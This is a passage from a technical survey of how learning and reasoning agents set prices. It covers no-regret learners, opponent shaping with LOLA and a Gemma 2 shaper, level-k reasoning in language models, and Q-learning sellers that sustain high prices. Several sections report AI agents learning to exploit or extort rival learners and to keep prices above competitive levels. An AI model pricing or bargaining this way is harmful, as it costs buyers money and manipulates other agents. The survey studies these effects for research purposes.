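Nisan and Zerah consider the main limit of their result to be that domination-avoiding agents lack the foresight of Q-learners. Such agents cannot keep choosing a price that loses today in order to earn more later, which Nisan and Zerah compare to failing the marshmallow test of delayed gratification. "Sufficiently clever" agents in general may therefore not belong to this class. However, foresight may not be why Q-learners charge high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find that their trained Q-learners "retaliate" against any unexpected price, even an increase, which is hard to explain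 if they learned to retaliate to deter price cuts.

### What a strategist can take from a learner

A learner that competes well against similar learners may still lose to a player that anticipates how it learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan compare what this player, the strategist, earns with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a fixed mix of actions to which the other player gives its best reply. The payoffs in their example are below, with the strategist's first and the learner's second.

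| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the strategist loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it cannot average more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

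The strategist can do better against a mean-based learner by changing its behaviour halfway through. Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest running total.

| Point in the game | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's choice from here | Strategist's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
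| After 500 rounds of Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| After 50 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| After 450 more rounds of Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

The strategist averages 0.9 per round. Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it because it did badly in the first half. The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so it has no external regret. Its swap regret is large, because playing Mid in the 450 rounds when it chose Right would have earned it 450 more. A learner that minimised swap regret would judge Right only on the rounds in which it had played Right, and would soon switch to Mid.

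Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that a strategist can earn at least close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The strategist cannot earn more than that value, on average, if the learner also has no swap regret, if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Exploitation is harder when the strategist does not know the learner's payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the time needed to find the best commitment against mean-based learners grows exponentially with the number of actions. Against learners without swap regret, which are harder to exploit, the time grows only polynomially. Facing several learners can also weaken the strategist. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the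 strategist earns less than the Stackelberg value.

### High prices without threats

A seller that avoids swap regret keeps its rival from earning more than the Stackelberg value, but in a pricing game the rival can earn that value while prices are high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, studies two sellers with zero costs that charge between 0 and 1, where the cheaper one wins every buyer. Competitive prices are close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. One seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm. The other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does, so it cannot threaten to retaliate.

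Suppose the second seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. It therefore learns to charge 0.50 and earns 0.25 on average. The random seller makes the sale when its own price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, even though neither seller punishes the other.

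The random seller can earn more by choosing high prices more often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distribution numerically and found that each seller earned about 0.37, with an average price of about 0.74. With very fine price steps, a distribution in which the chance of a price above $p$ is $1/(ep)$ gives the same figures. The learner then earns $p\times 1/(ep)=1/e$, or about 0.37, at any price between 0.37 and 1, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes it prefer the highest price. The random seller charges close to 1 about 37 per cent of the time and otherwise undercuts the learner.

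If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per period by switching to another algorithm, because the learner already best-responds to a fixed distribution and the random seller already earns the Stackelberg value. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their main results to a logit market in which buyers are very sensitive to price and never leave. In the standard logit market, a seller that held its price at 1.64 would lead a no-regret learner to charge about 1.55. These are the same prices as in Brown and MacKay's model of a slow and a fast seller.

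Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but denies that this is collusion. He argues that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, and that only the random seller here behaves non-competitively, since the learner does what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand is stable. He would require every seller to avoid swap regret, which would also rule out the random seller's behavior. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the original paper, sees a difficulty with this remedy. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", he says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, and that has not historically been illegal.

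Hartline is more convincing about the word, since a learner that would respond the same way to an ordinary change in demand has not colluded with anyone. But the example also shows a weakness in regret as a measure of good pricing. Against a learner that charges almost 1, the random seller could apparently have earned almost 1 by always undercutting slightly, so its regret is about 0.6 per period. That calculation holds the learner's prices fixed. In reality, the learner would have lowered its prices too, and the random seller would not have earned those high profits.

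### Opponent shaping

The random seller influences its rival without modelling how the rival learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built such a model into LOLA, the method that began opponent shaping. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings $\theta_1$ to raise its payoff $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, taking the rival's settings $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent maximises its payoff after the rival's next learning step:

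$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial\theta_2}$$

where $\eta$ is the rival's assumed step size. The rival's step depends on $\theta_1$, so the direction in which the agent adjusts its own settings becomes approximately

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}$$

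The second term is the benefit of influencing what the rival learns. In Brown and MacKay's linear market, each seller's sales are $1-p+r$ and costs are zero. At the competitive price of 1.00, the first term is zero, so an ordinary learner stops there. The second term equals $\eta$, so a LOLA seller keeps raising its price. With $\eta=0.1$, it settles at 1.07 and an ordinary learner facing it settles at 1.04. With $\eta=0.5$, the step that the LOLA seller assumes its rival will take is large enough to reach the rival's best reply. The prices are then 1.50 and 1.25, the same as when a slow seller faces an instant one.

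Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-action game with the same conflict as pricing, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. Ordinary learners end in mutual defection, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. However, each LOLA agent assumes that its rival is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return.

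*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts M-FOS, a method that learns from experience how to steer a rival, to Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. Two copies of the model played each other in games of 20 rounds. One copy updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt and updated only after five successive games, so it was trained on the consequences of its rival's learning.

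| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its rival cooperating, then gradually defected more. An ordinary learner given the fuller record of past play did not achieve the same result. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by coordinating, the shaper helped its rival as much as itself.

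The rival's payoff was 0.10, but it could have secured at least 1.00 per round by always defecting, so it had large external regret. A no-regret learner would not have stayed in that position. By Deng, Schneider and Sivan's result for learners with two actions, no strategist could average more than 1.00 against a no-regret learner in this game. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness of the standard training method used on the language model, which other learners may not share.

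In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to shape each other without a special shaping method. They trained small sequence models, which predict the next item from the history so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies drawn at random. Agents didn't know which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from play and adapt during the game.

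That ability to adapt made the agents exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze one agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate while keeping most of the benefit. But when two of these extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. If the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or trained them only against each other, the agents defected.

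Weis and colleagues present cooperation as desirable, but between competing sellers it would mean high prices. Their agents learn both within a game and, more slowly, across games. The slower learning rewards them for how a rival adapts later in the same game. Nisan and Zerah's theorem excludes this kind of foresight. Neither study tested whether the same process would raise prices in a market with many possible prices, since both used games with two actions.

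### Cycles and chaos

No-regret guarantees concern averages over time, and behaviour can keep changing even when its average settles. Hartline's review illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises ties. If play starts with rock against scissors and each player always makes the best reply to the other's last move, play cycles through all six untied combinations forever. The share of time spent on each combination still converges, and the overall pattern leaves neither player with swap regret.

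In the logit market, repeatedly eliminating dominated prices leaves only a narrow band, so sellers that avoid dominated prices end up pricing within it. The same process eliminates nothing in rock-paper-scissors, because every move is the best reply to some other move.

Even in a market with a stable competitive price, learners can overshoot it if they adjust too sharply. Suppose two copies of a program start at the same price in the linear market and change it each period by a percentage proportional to the profit from a small increase. With a step size of $\eta$, their common price follows

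$$p_{t+1}=p_t\left[1+\eta\,(1-p_t)\right]$$

This is a form of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. For $\eta$ below 2, the price converges to the competitive level of 1.00. Between 2 and about 2.57, it repeats a cycle. For most larger values up to 3, it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting price grow until the price paths are unrelated. At $\eta=3$, starting prices of 0.500 and 0.501 lead to prices of 0.38 and 0.07 after ten periods. The long-run average is about 0.67, so instability here lowers prices. If the two sellers start at slightly different prices, instability begins at a much lower $\eta$, because any gap between their prices grows once $\eta$ exceeds two thirds.

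Smaller steps prevent this overshooting, and the usual no-regret guarantees also require them. For 15 prices and 10,000 periods, the recommended $\varepsilon$ for exponential weights is about 0.016. But with smaller steps, sellers who start at high prices take longer to compete them away. The firms in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model choose this delay on purpose.

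## Theory of higher-order beliefs: what sellers and traders expect others to expect

The learners described so far respond to what rivals have done, or to how rivals learn. An agent can also form higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe, including their beliefs about the agent itself. These beliefs matter most when several agents have to act at once with little history. A seller considering a price increase has to guess whether its rival will follow, and the rival's decision depends on what it expects the first seller to do next.

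### Level-k reasoning

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason that way picks 22.2, and two more rounds of the same reasoning lead to 14.8 and 9.9. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, a player could win by picking a lower one.

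Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the others, and a player at any higher level makes the best reply to players one level below. In the guessing game, a level-k player picks $(2/3)^k\times 50$. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) also describes a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. If level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players, a level-2 player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7.

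People usually reason only a few steps ahead about what others will choose. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, summarise a 1995 experiment by Rosemarie Nagel in which no student chose 0, the equilibrium, in the first round and the average was 36.7. A player does best by reasoning one step further than everyone else. The winning number in such a group is about 24.5, so a player who chose 0 would lose.

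The same steps apply to prices. If a level-0 seller in the logit market charges the monopoly price, higher levels follow the chain of best replies in Nisan and Zerah's proof, so a level-1 seller charges 1.66 and a level-2 seller charges 1.55. Sellers that reason only one or two steps therefore start above the competitive price, even if nobody threatens to retaliate.

Keynes thought that investors reason in a similar way. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes a 1936 passage in which he compared professional investment to a newspaper contest where readers win by picking the faces that other readers like best. He wrote that investors try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

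### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long but finite chain of this kind can lead to very different behaviour than common knowledge does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* describes a game in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51, in which case both should choose A, and good with probability 0.49, in which case both would do best to choose B. Only Lizzi sees the conditions. If they are good, her computer emails Joanna's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer sent.

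Suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. In good conditions, two players who choose B earn 2 each, a player who chooses B alone loses 4, and a player who chooses A earns nothing. In bad conditions B always does worse than A. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Lizzi chooses A if conditions are bad.
2. If Joanna receives no message, the chance that conditions are bad is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.0049), or 99 per cent, so she also chooses A.
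3. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The chance that it was the message is slightly over half, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would lose Lizzi about 1 on average, so she chooses A although she knows that conditions are good.
4. If Joanna's computer sent one reply and heard nothing back, she faces the same odds about Lizzi and chooses A.

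The argument repeats for any number of messages. Even after fifty confirmations, both players choose A.

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. The result depends on players who can follow every step of the argument, which gets longer with each extra message. Shallow reasoning can therefore help agents coordinate, since players who reason only two or three steps ahead would choose B after a handful of messages.

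Raising a price resembles choosing B, because a seller that does it alone loses profit. Sellers have an advantage over Lizzi and Joanna: both sellers see a posted price at the same time, so no confirmation can get lost. But a seller can't tell from a rival's price how that rival will respond to the seller's next move.

### Global games: how private signals select one outcome

Investors deciding whether to leave a fund face a similar problem in a larger group. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, analyse it with the theory of global games, citing work by Carlsson and van Damme (1993) and by Morris and Shin (1998). Their example fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom are deciding whether to redeem, meaning to take their money out. An investor who redeems receives 1. For each of these payments the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because a hurried sale is costly. If $W$ investors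 redeem, an investor who stays receives

$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the fund's investments.

If nobody redeems, staying pays $2\theta$, which is more than 1 whenever $\theta$ is above 0.50. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, the fraction falls to 0.65, and staying is better only if $\theta$ is above 0.76. When $\theta$ is common knowledge, there are two equilibria for every value between 0.50 and 0.76, one in which all 30 investors stay and one in which all 30 redeem. At $\theta=0.60$, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if the others stay and 0.79 if they redeem.

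Now suppose each investor sees only a private estimate of $\theta$ with a small random error. An investor whose estimate is well below 0.50 redeems whatever the others do. An investor whose estimate is just above 0.50 expects about half the others to have lower estimates and redeem, so it redeems too. That gives investors with slightly higher estimates a reason to redeem, and the argument continues upwards. A matching argument for staying works downwards from 0.76.

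Both arguments lead to the same threshold. An investor at the threshold cannot tell how its estimate ranks among the 30 estimates, so it treats every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 as equally likely. The fraction in the formula averages 0.874 over those cases. Staying and redeeming are therefore equally good at $\theta=1/(2\times 0.874)$, or about 0.57.

Private doubt thus leaves only one equilibrium, but panics can still occur in it. If $\theta$ is 0.55, each investor would receive 1.10 if all of them stayed. With errors of up to 0.05 in either direction, about 72 per cent redeem instead. The same formulas show how the cost of selling assets affects the threshold.

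| Assets sold to pay out 1 | Range of $\theta$ with two equilibria | Threshold with private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 1.35 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.61 |

This result requires investors to have different information. If all 30 ran the same program on the same data, each could work out the others' estimates, and both outcomes would again be possible. Anand and colleagues report that Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) also used a global game to study AI in finance, and found that shared data and faster reactions can make the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt. Learning agents may also settle on one outcome even when they all have the same information. When everyone could see $\theta$, the Q-learning investors in *Ex Machina* switched at about 0.56, the same point as a level-1 investor, which expects the others to choose at random.

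### Collusion with partial mutual understanding

In the usual theory of tacit collusion, every seller knows the strategies that support the high price. In *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding* (Harrington, 2017), sellers share the belief that rivals will at least match any price rise, but they have no common understanding of who will lead, when, or to what price. Under some conditions, prices still rise above the competitive level, but they stay below the highest price that sellers could sustain in equilibrium.

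A calculation in the logit market shows why prices might stop short. A seller that leads a small price rise loses buyers for one period, then gains once its rival has matched the rise. As the price climbs, leading costs more and the later gain shrinks. With $q$ for each seller's share of buyers, the two effects balance at

$$p=1+\frac{0.25}{1-(1+\delta)\,q}$$

The formula gives the competitive price at $\delta=0$ and the monopoly price at $\delta=1$. At $\delta=0.5$, sellers stop raising prices at about 1.71, although the threat of permanent retaliation could support 1.93. At the usual value of $\delta=0.95$, they stop at 1.91, so patient sellers lose little by relying on price leadership.

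Choosing a leader may be a bigger obstacle. If one seller raises its price from 1.47 to 1.71, it earns 0.18 in the period before its rival follows, while the rival earns 0.31. Both would rather follow, and their shared belief does not determine who goes first, though express communication could. Harrington (2011) concluded in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, an earlier version of the theory, that colluding tacitly limits how far sellers can raise prices.

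Harrington's theory assumes that sellers believe rivals will match their price rises, so it does not show how learning agents would acquire that belief. They might acquire it if a program matches rises so consistently that its rivals learn to count on it, much as sellers do with tit-for-tat in Lamba and Zhuk's model.

### When anticipation stabilises a price

Expectations can also move a price directly. Suppose the price in each period is

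$$p_t=a+b\,\bar e_t$$

where $\bar e_t$ is the average price that agents expect and $b$ is the feedback coefficient, which measures how strongly expectations affect the outcome. Unless $b=1$, expectations are correct at only one price, $p^*=a/(1-b)$. If everyone expects the last price to recur, then $\bar e_t=p_{t-1}$. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides gives

$$p_t-p^*=b\,(p_{t-1}-p^*)=b^t\,(p_0-p^*)$$

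The gap between the price and its resting level is therefore multiplied by $b$ each period. In the table, the resting level is 100 and the price starts at 110.

| $b$ | $a$ | Price in the next four periods | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 105.0, 102.5, 101.3, 100.6 | Converges |
| −0.5 | 150 | 95.0, 102.5, 98.8, 100.6 | Converges in shrinking swings |
| −1.2 | 220 | 88.0, 114.4, 82.7, 120.7 | Swings outward |
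| 1.2 | −20 | 112.0, 114.4, 117.3, 120.7 | Moves steadily away |

At $b=-1$ the price alternates between two values forever. At $b=1$ it changes by $a$ every period, or stays constant if $a$ is zero.

A negative $b$ can arise when farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. A positive $b$ arises when agents want to move in the same direction as others, as in the guessing game, where $b=2/3$. In the logit market, sellers that make the best short-run reply have a $b$ of about 0.42 near the competitive price, so their reactions die out. In a financial market, $b$ could exceed 1 if many traders bought because they expected a rise and few were willing to sell to them.

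Now suppose agents anticipate each other. If they foresee that everyone else expects the last price, they expect the gap to be $b$ times the last gap, and the actual gap becomes $b^2$ times the last gap. With $k$ steps of anticipation, it becomes $b^{k+1}$ times the last gap. Anticipation therefore stabilises the price if $b$ lies between −1 and 1, and destabilises it outside that range. With five steps, a gap of 10 shrinks to 0.16 at $b=0.5$ and grows to 29.9 at $b=1.2$. Agents could avoid this growth if $a$ and $b$ were common knowledge and everyone solved for $p^*$ directly. Otherwise, reasoning a few steps ahead in an unstable market can be worse than not reasoning ahead.

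Slower learning can stop the price swings that occur when $b$ is below −1, but it can't prevent divergence when $b$ is above 1. If agents move their expectations a fraction $g$ of the way towards each new price, the gap between their expectations and the equilibrium price is multiplied by $1-g(1-b)$ each period. With $b=-1.2$ and $g=0.5$, the multiplier is −0.1 and the swings almost disappear after one period. With $b=1.2$, it is above 1 for every positive $g$, so slower learning only delays the divergence. Extrapolation can destabilise a market even when $b$ is below 1. At $b=0.95$, prices swing more and more widely if agents expect each price change to be followed by another 1.2 times as large.

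People also respond to the direction of feedback. Alekseenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanaki and colleagues (2019) with two guessing games that had the same equilibrium. Players wanted to move in the same direction as everyone else in one game and in the opposite direction in the other. Choices in the two games began to diverge once groups had five players.

### How many steps language models reason

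Alekseenko and colleagues gave five language models from 2024 the same guessing games that earlier researchers had given to people. The prompt described the opponents, and each model played each game 50 times. The table gives average choices for three of the models in 18-player games.

| Opponents in the prompt | Human average | Two-thirds of it | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
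| Undergraduates, various subjects | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The models adjusted to their opponents, but they overestimated how deeply the experts would reason. They also missed the solution to the easier two-player game, where the lower number always wins, so 0 is never worse than any other choice. All five models averaged between 10 and 46 in these games.

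Familiar games are a doubtful test because their answers may be in the models' training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces four games in which nearly every depth of reasoning leads to a different action. In one, a player asks for 50 to 70 units and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

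When Zhang and Sarkar told the models the opponent's level, three of the four chose the right action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, at depths of up to ten steps. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41 to 54 per cent, mainly because it stopped one step short at greater depths. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) puts people's limit at one or two steps, even when they have plenty of time and can write things down. It argues that the limit for reasoning models comes instead from their computing budget, context length and training data.

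The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past actions. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent in the game with the bonus of 24, but fell to between 10 and 18 per cent in an auction and below 3 per cent in a bargaining game. Markets pose this harder problem because sellers do not announce how deeply they reason. Reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, may be better at this inference. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the non-reasoning GPT-5.4 mini became less accurate as the number of inference steps grew, while reasoning models did better with two steps than with one.

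In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied whether models from the older Qwen 2.5 family revise their beliefs during a game. In a repeated game where players contribute to a shared pot, people gradually contributed less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also did not defect in the last round when the prompt identified it. The argument that collusion breaks down when the last period is known may therefore not apply to such agents.

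Deeper reasoning also does little good if an agent misjudges its opponents. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) matched models against recorded human play in the two-thirds game. The best, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 17 per cent of sessions, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent. These rates are hard to judge on their own because the chance of winning by luck depends on the size of the group. But they suggest that more capable models are not automatically better at anticipating people.

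People may misjudge the models as well. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0.

How much such errors matter depends on the market. In the logit market, misjudging a rival by one step changes a seller's best price from 1.55 to 1.51. Such an error can cost far more in a fund near its redemption threshold, where a small change in beliefs can make investors run instead of stay.

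### Asymmetric understanding

These theories all assume that agents describe the world in the same terms. Investors in a global game may have different estimates of $\theta$, but they agree on what $\theta$ means and how it affects their money. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's August symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI could undermine this assumption.

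Brunnermeier says that two parties share an understanding if each can translate the other's categories and causal claims into its own. For a given set of questions, understanding is asymmetric if one party can reliably anticipate the other's responses while the other systematically misreads it. He thinks AI agents may gain this advantage because they learn from a vast record of human writing, while people cannot translate a neural network's decision rule into human concepts. People would then learn less from prices because they would not know how those prices reflected other traders' information. They would also hesitate to trade against price moves they could not explain, removing a source of stability. He uses this speculative scenario to argue for simpler rules and separate trading venues.

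In several existing theories, one party understands more than another. A level-3 player can predict a level-2 player, who wrongly expects a level-1 opponent. Brunnermeier calls this "asymmetric thinking under symmetric understanding", because the level-2 player could follow the extra step if someone explained it. Other economists model people who are unaware of some possibilities, or whose mistaken beliefs about causes a better-informed party can exploit. Brunnermeier argues that the models of mistaken causal beliefs still use variables that everyone shares, so translation between the parties is possible in principle.

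These ordinary models can produce much of the harm Brunnermeier fears. Brown and MacKay's slow seller, for example, charges more because it mistakes its rival's quick reactions for buyers' indifference to price, though one sentence can explain the error. Brunnermeier's scenario goes beyond these models only if people continue to misread an agent after studying it. His main example does not show this. In a 2016 match of the board game Go, expert commentators took the 37th move by the program AlphaGo for a mistake, but they later understood its logic, and he accepts that the asymmetry then disappeared. In a market, though, traders may lose money before anyone works out what happened.

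Evidence that AI agents understand people is also mixed. Huang and colleagues found that even the best predictions of an individual's next move in economic games were off by about 18 points on a 100-point scale. Leading general-purpose models predicted the average person's response more closely, but they reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the spread in human responses. Knowing the average may be enough to profit from a crowd's habits, but predicting a run also requires knowing the spread, because the share of investors who redeem depends on how widely their estimates differ.

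Two AI traders may be equally unable to understand each other, which Brunnermeier calls mutual non-understanding. Because his definition is relative to a set of questions, researchers could test it one question at a time. They could ask people to forecast how an AI seller will respond to a price cut, ask the AI seller to forecast how people will respond to the same cut, and then give both sides a record of past responses. If understanding is asymmetric in the AI's favor, people's forecasts should remain worse even after they study the record.

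## Simulations of reinforcement-learning sellers

Theory shows that expected retaliation can support high prices, but it does not show that a program with no knowledge of its market would learn to retaliate. Most of the evidence on that question comes from simulations of Q-learning sellers. Many researchers have found that these sellers can reach high prices, but they disagree about the cause, which affects whether such prices would persist outside a simulation.

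### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in the logit market, with 15 possible prices and a memory of one period. In period $t$, each seller picks a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$. In the main experiment $\beta$ is 0.000004, so this probability falls slowly enough for random choices alone to reach each of the 3,375 cells in a seller's Q-table about 20 times. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each ending when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods.

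The average collusion index was 0.85, the level two sellers would reach if both charged about 1.77. Calvano and colleagues then tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. With mid-range settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average.

In about half of the main sessions, each seller's final strategy was a best reply to the other's. On average, switching to a best reply would have raised a seller's long-run profit by only about 0.2 per cent. The two sellers often divided the gains unevenly. Although they were identical at the start, they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions.

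| Change to the standard market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Random shifts in demand, small or larger | 0.80 or 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Some of these declines may be due to poorer learning. Four sellers need tables with over 750,000 cells, but the researchers kept the exploration schedule the same. When they gave three sellers more time to explore, the index rose to about 0.75.

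### Forcing a price cut

High profits alone do not explain why neither seller undercuts the other, so Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had finished learning, made one cut its price for a single period, and recorded what followed. The table shows average prices for sessions in which both sellers had settled at 1.78. The profits follow from the logit formula.

| Period | Price-cutter's price | Rival's price | Price-cutter's profit |
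|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 |

A seller forced to cut its price gains 0.032 in the first period and loses 0.074 in the next. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut lowers the seller's discounted profit by about 3 per cent, or 60 per cent of one period's profit. Across all starting prices, more than 95 per cent of forced cuts are unprofitable.

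The price-cutter also keeps its price low in the second period, although its rival was still charging 1.78 in the first. Calvano and colleagues infer that the price-cutter anticipates the punishment. If they force a small cut, to 1.74, the seller then lowers its price by a further 11 per cent. They argue that a system that was only returning to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

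Two other checks support this explanation. Prices fell close to the competitive level when the sellers had no memory and so could not retaliate. The index also fell to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35, just below the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price.

But both checks also change how well the sellers learn. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, so under the same exploration schedule the sellers would try each price at random about 17,000 times, instead of about 20 times in each state. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 makes new profits count 13 times as much relative to old estimates. The lower prices are therefore consistent with the retaliation explanation but do not prove it.

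### Sellers that take turns

*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) has two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, because competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same moment. Each seller keeps its price for two periods and responds only to its rival's current price. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller serves every buyer. Buyers want $1-p$ units at price $p$, so the monopoly price is 0.50, and each seller earns 0.125 when both charge it.

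With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits are above his competitive benchmark and neither seller can gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of these runs, the sellers earned the full monopoly profit.

Klein repeated the forced-deviation test on those 241 runs. A seller that cuts its price from 0.50 to 0.33 earns 0.222 instead of 0.125 for one period, but it loses more than it gained in the price war that follows. In each run, the price then jumps back to 0.50 in one step. The average price across runs appears to recover gradually only because the jumps happen at different times.

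With a finer grid of 25 possible prices, prices were less stable, and the sellers mostly ended in Edgeworth cycles. The same program made the costly jump back to a high price every time, because a trained Q-learner always responds to a given price in the same way. Its rival earned about the monopoly profit or more. Almost none of these runs ended in an equilibrium, but average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

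Klein also notes that his programs did no better than people had done in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of market.

### High prices because nobody tests a cut

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, show that prices can stay high even when sellers cannot retaliate. In their simulations, two programs sell identical products at a unit cost of 2 to buyers who will pay up to 10. The programs have no memory and give future profits no weight.

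Some of the programs learn only from the price they charged, as standard Q-learning does. They settled at a median price of 8.34 across 100 runs, and never below 5.06. Other programs also calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's price. These reached 2.13, a competitive price in this market, within about 105 periods in every run.

The high prices arise because each program stops testing alternatives too early. All its estimates start above any profit it could earn, so it tries one price after another and lowers each estimate when the price earns less than estimated. A price that the rival undercuts earns nothing, so its estimate falls further. Eventually both programs happen to charge the same price, say 8.34, and each earns 3.17. If that is higher than every other estimate in both tables, neither program tries another price again. Cutting to 8.24 would earn a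 seller 6.24, but its estimate for that price is low because it last tried it when the rival charged less.

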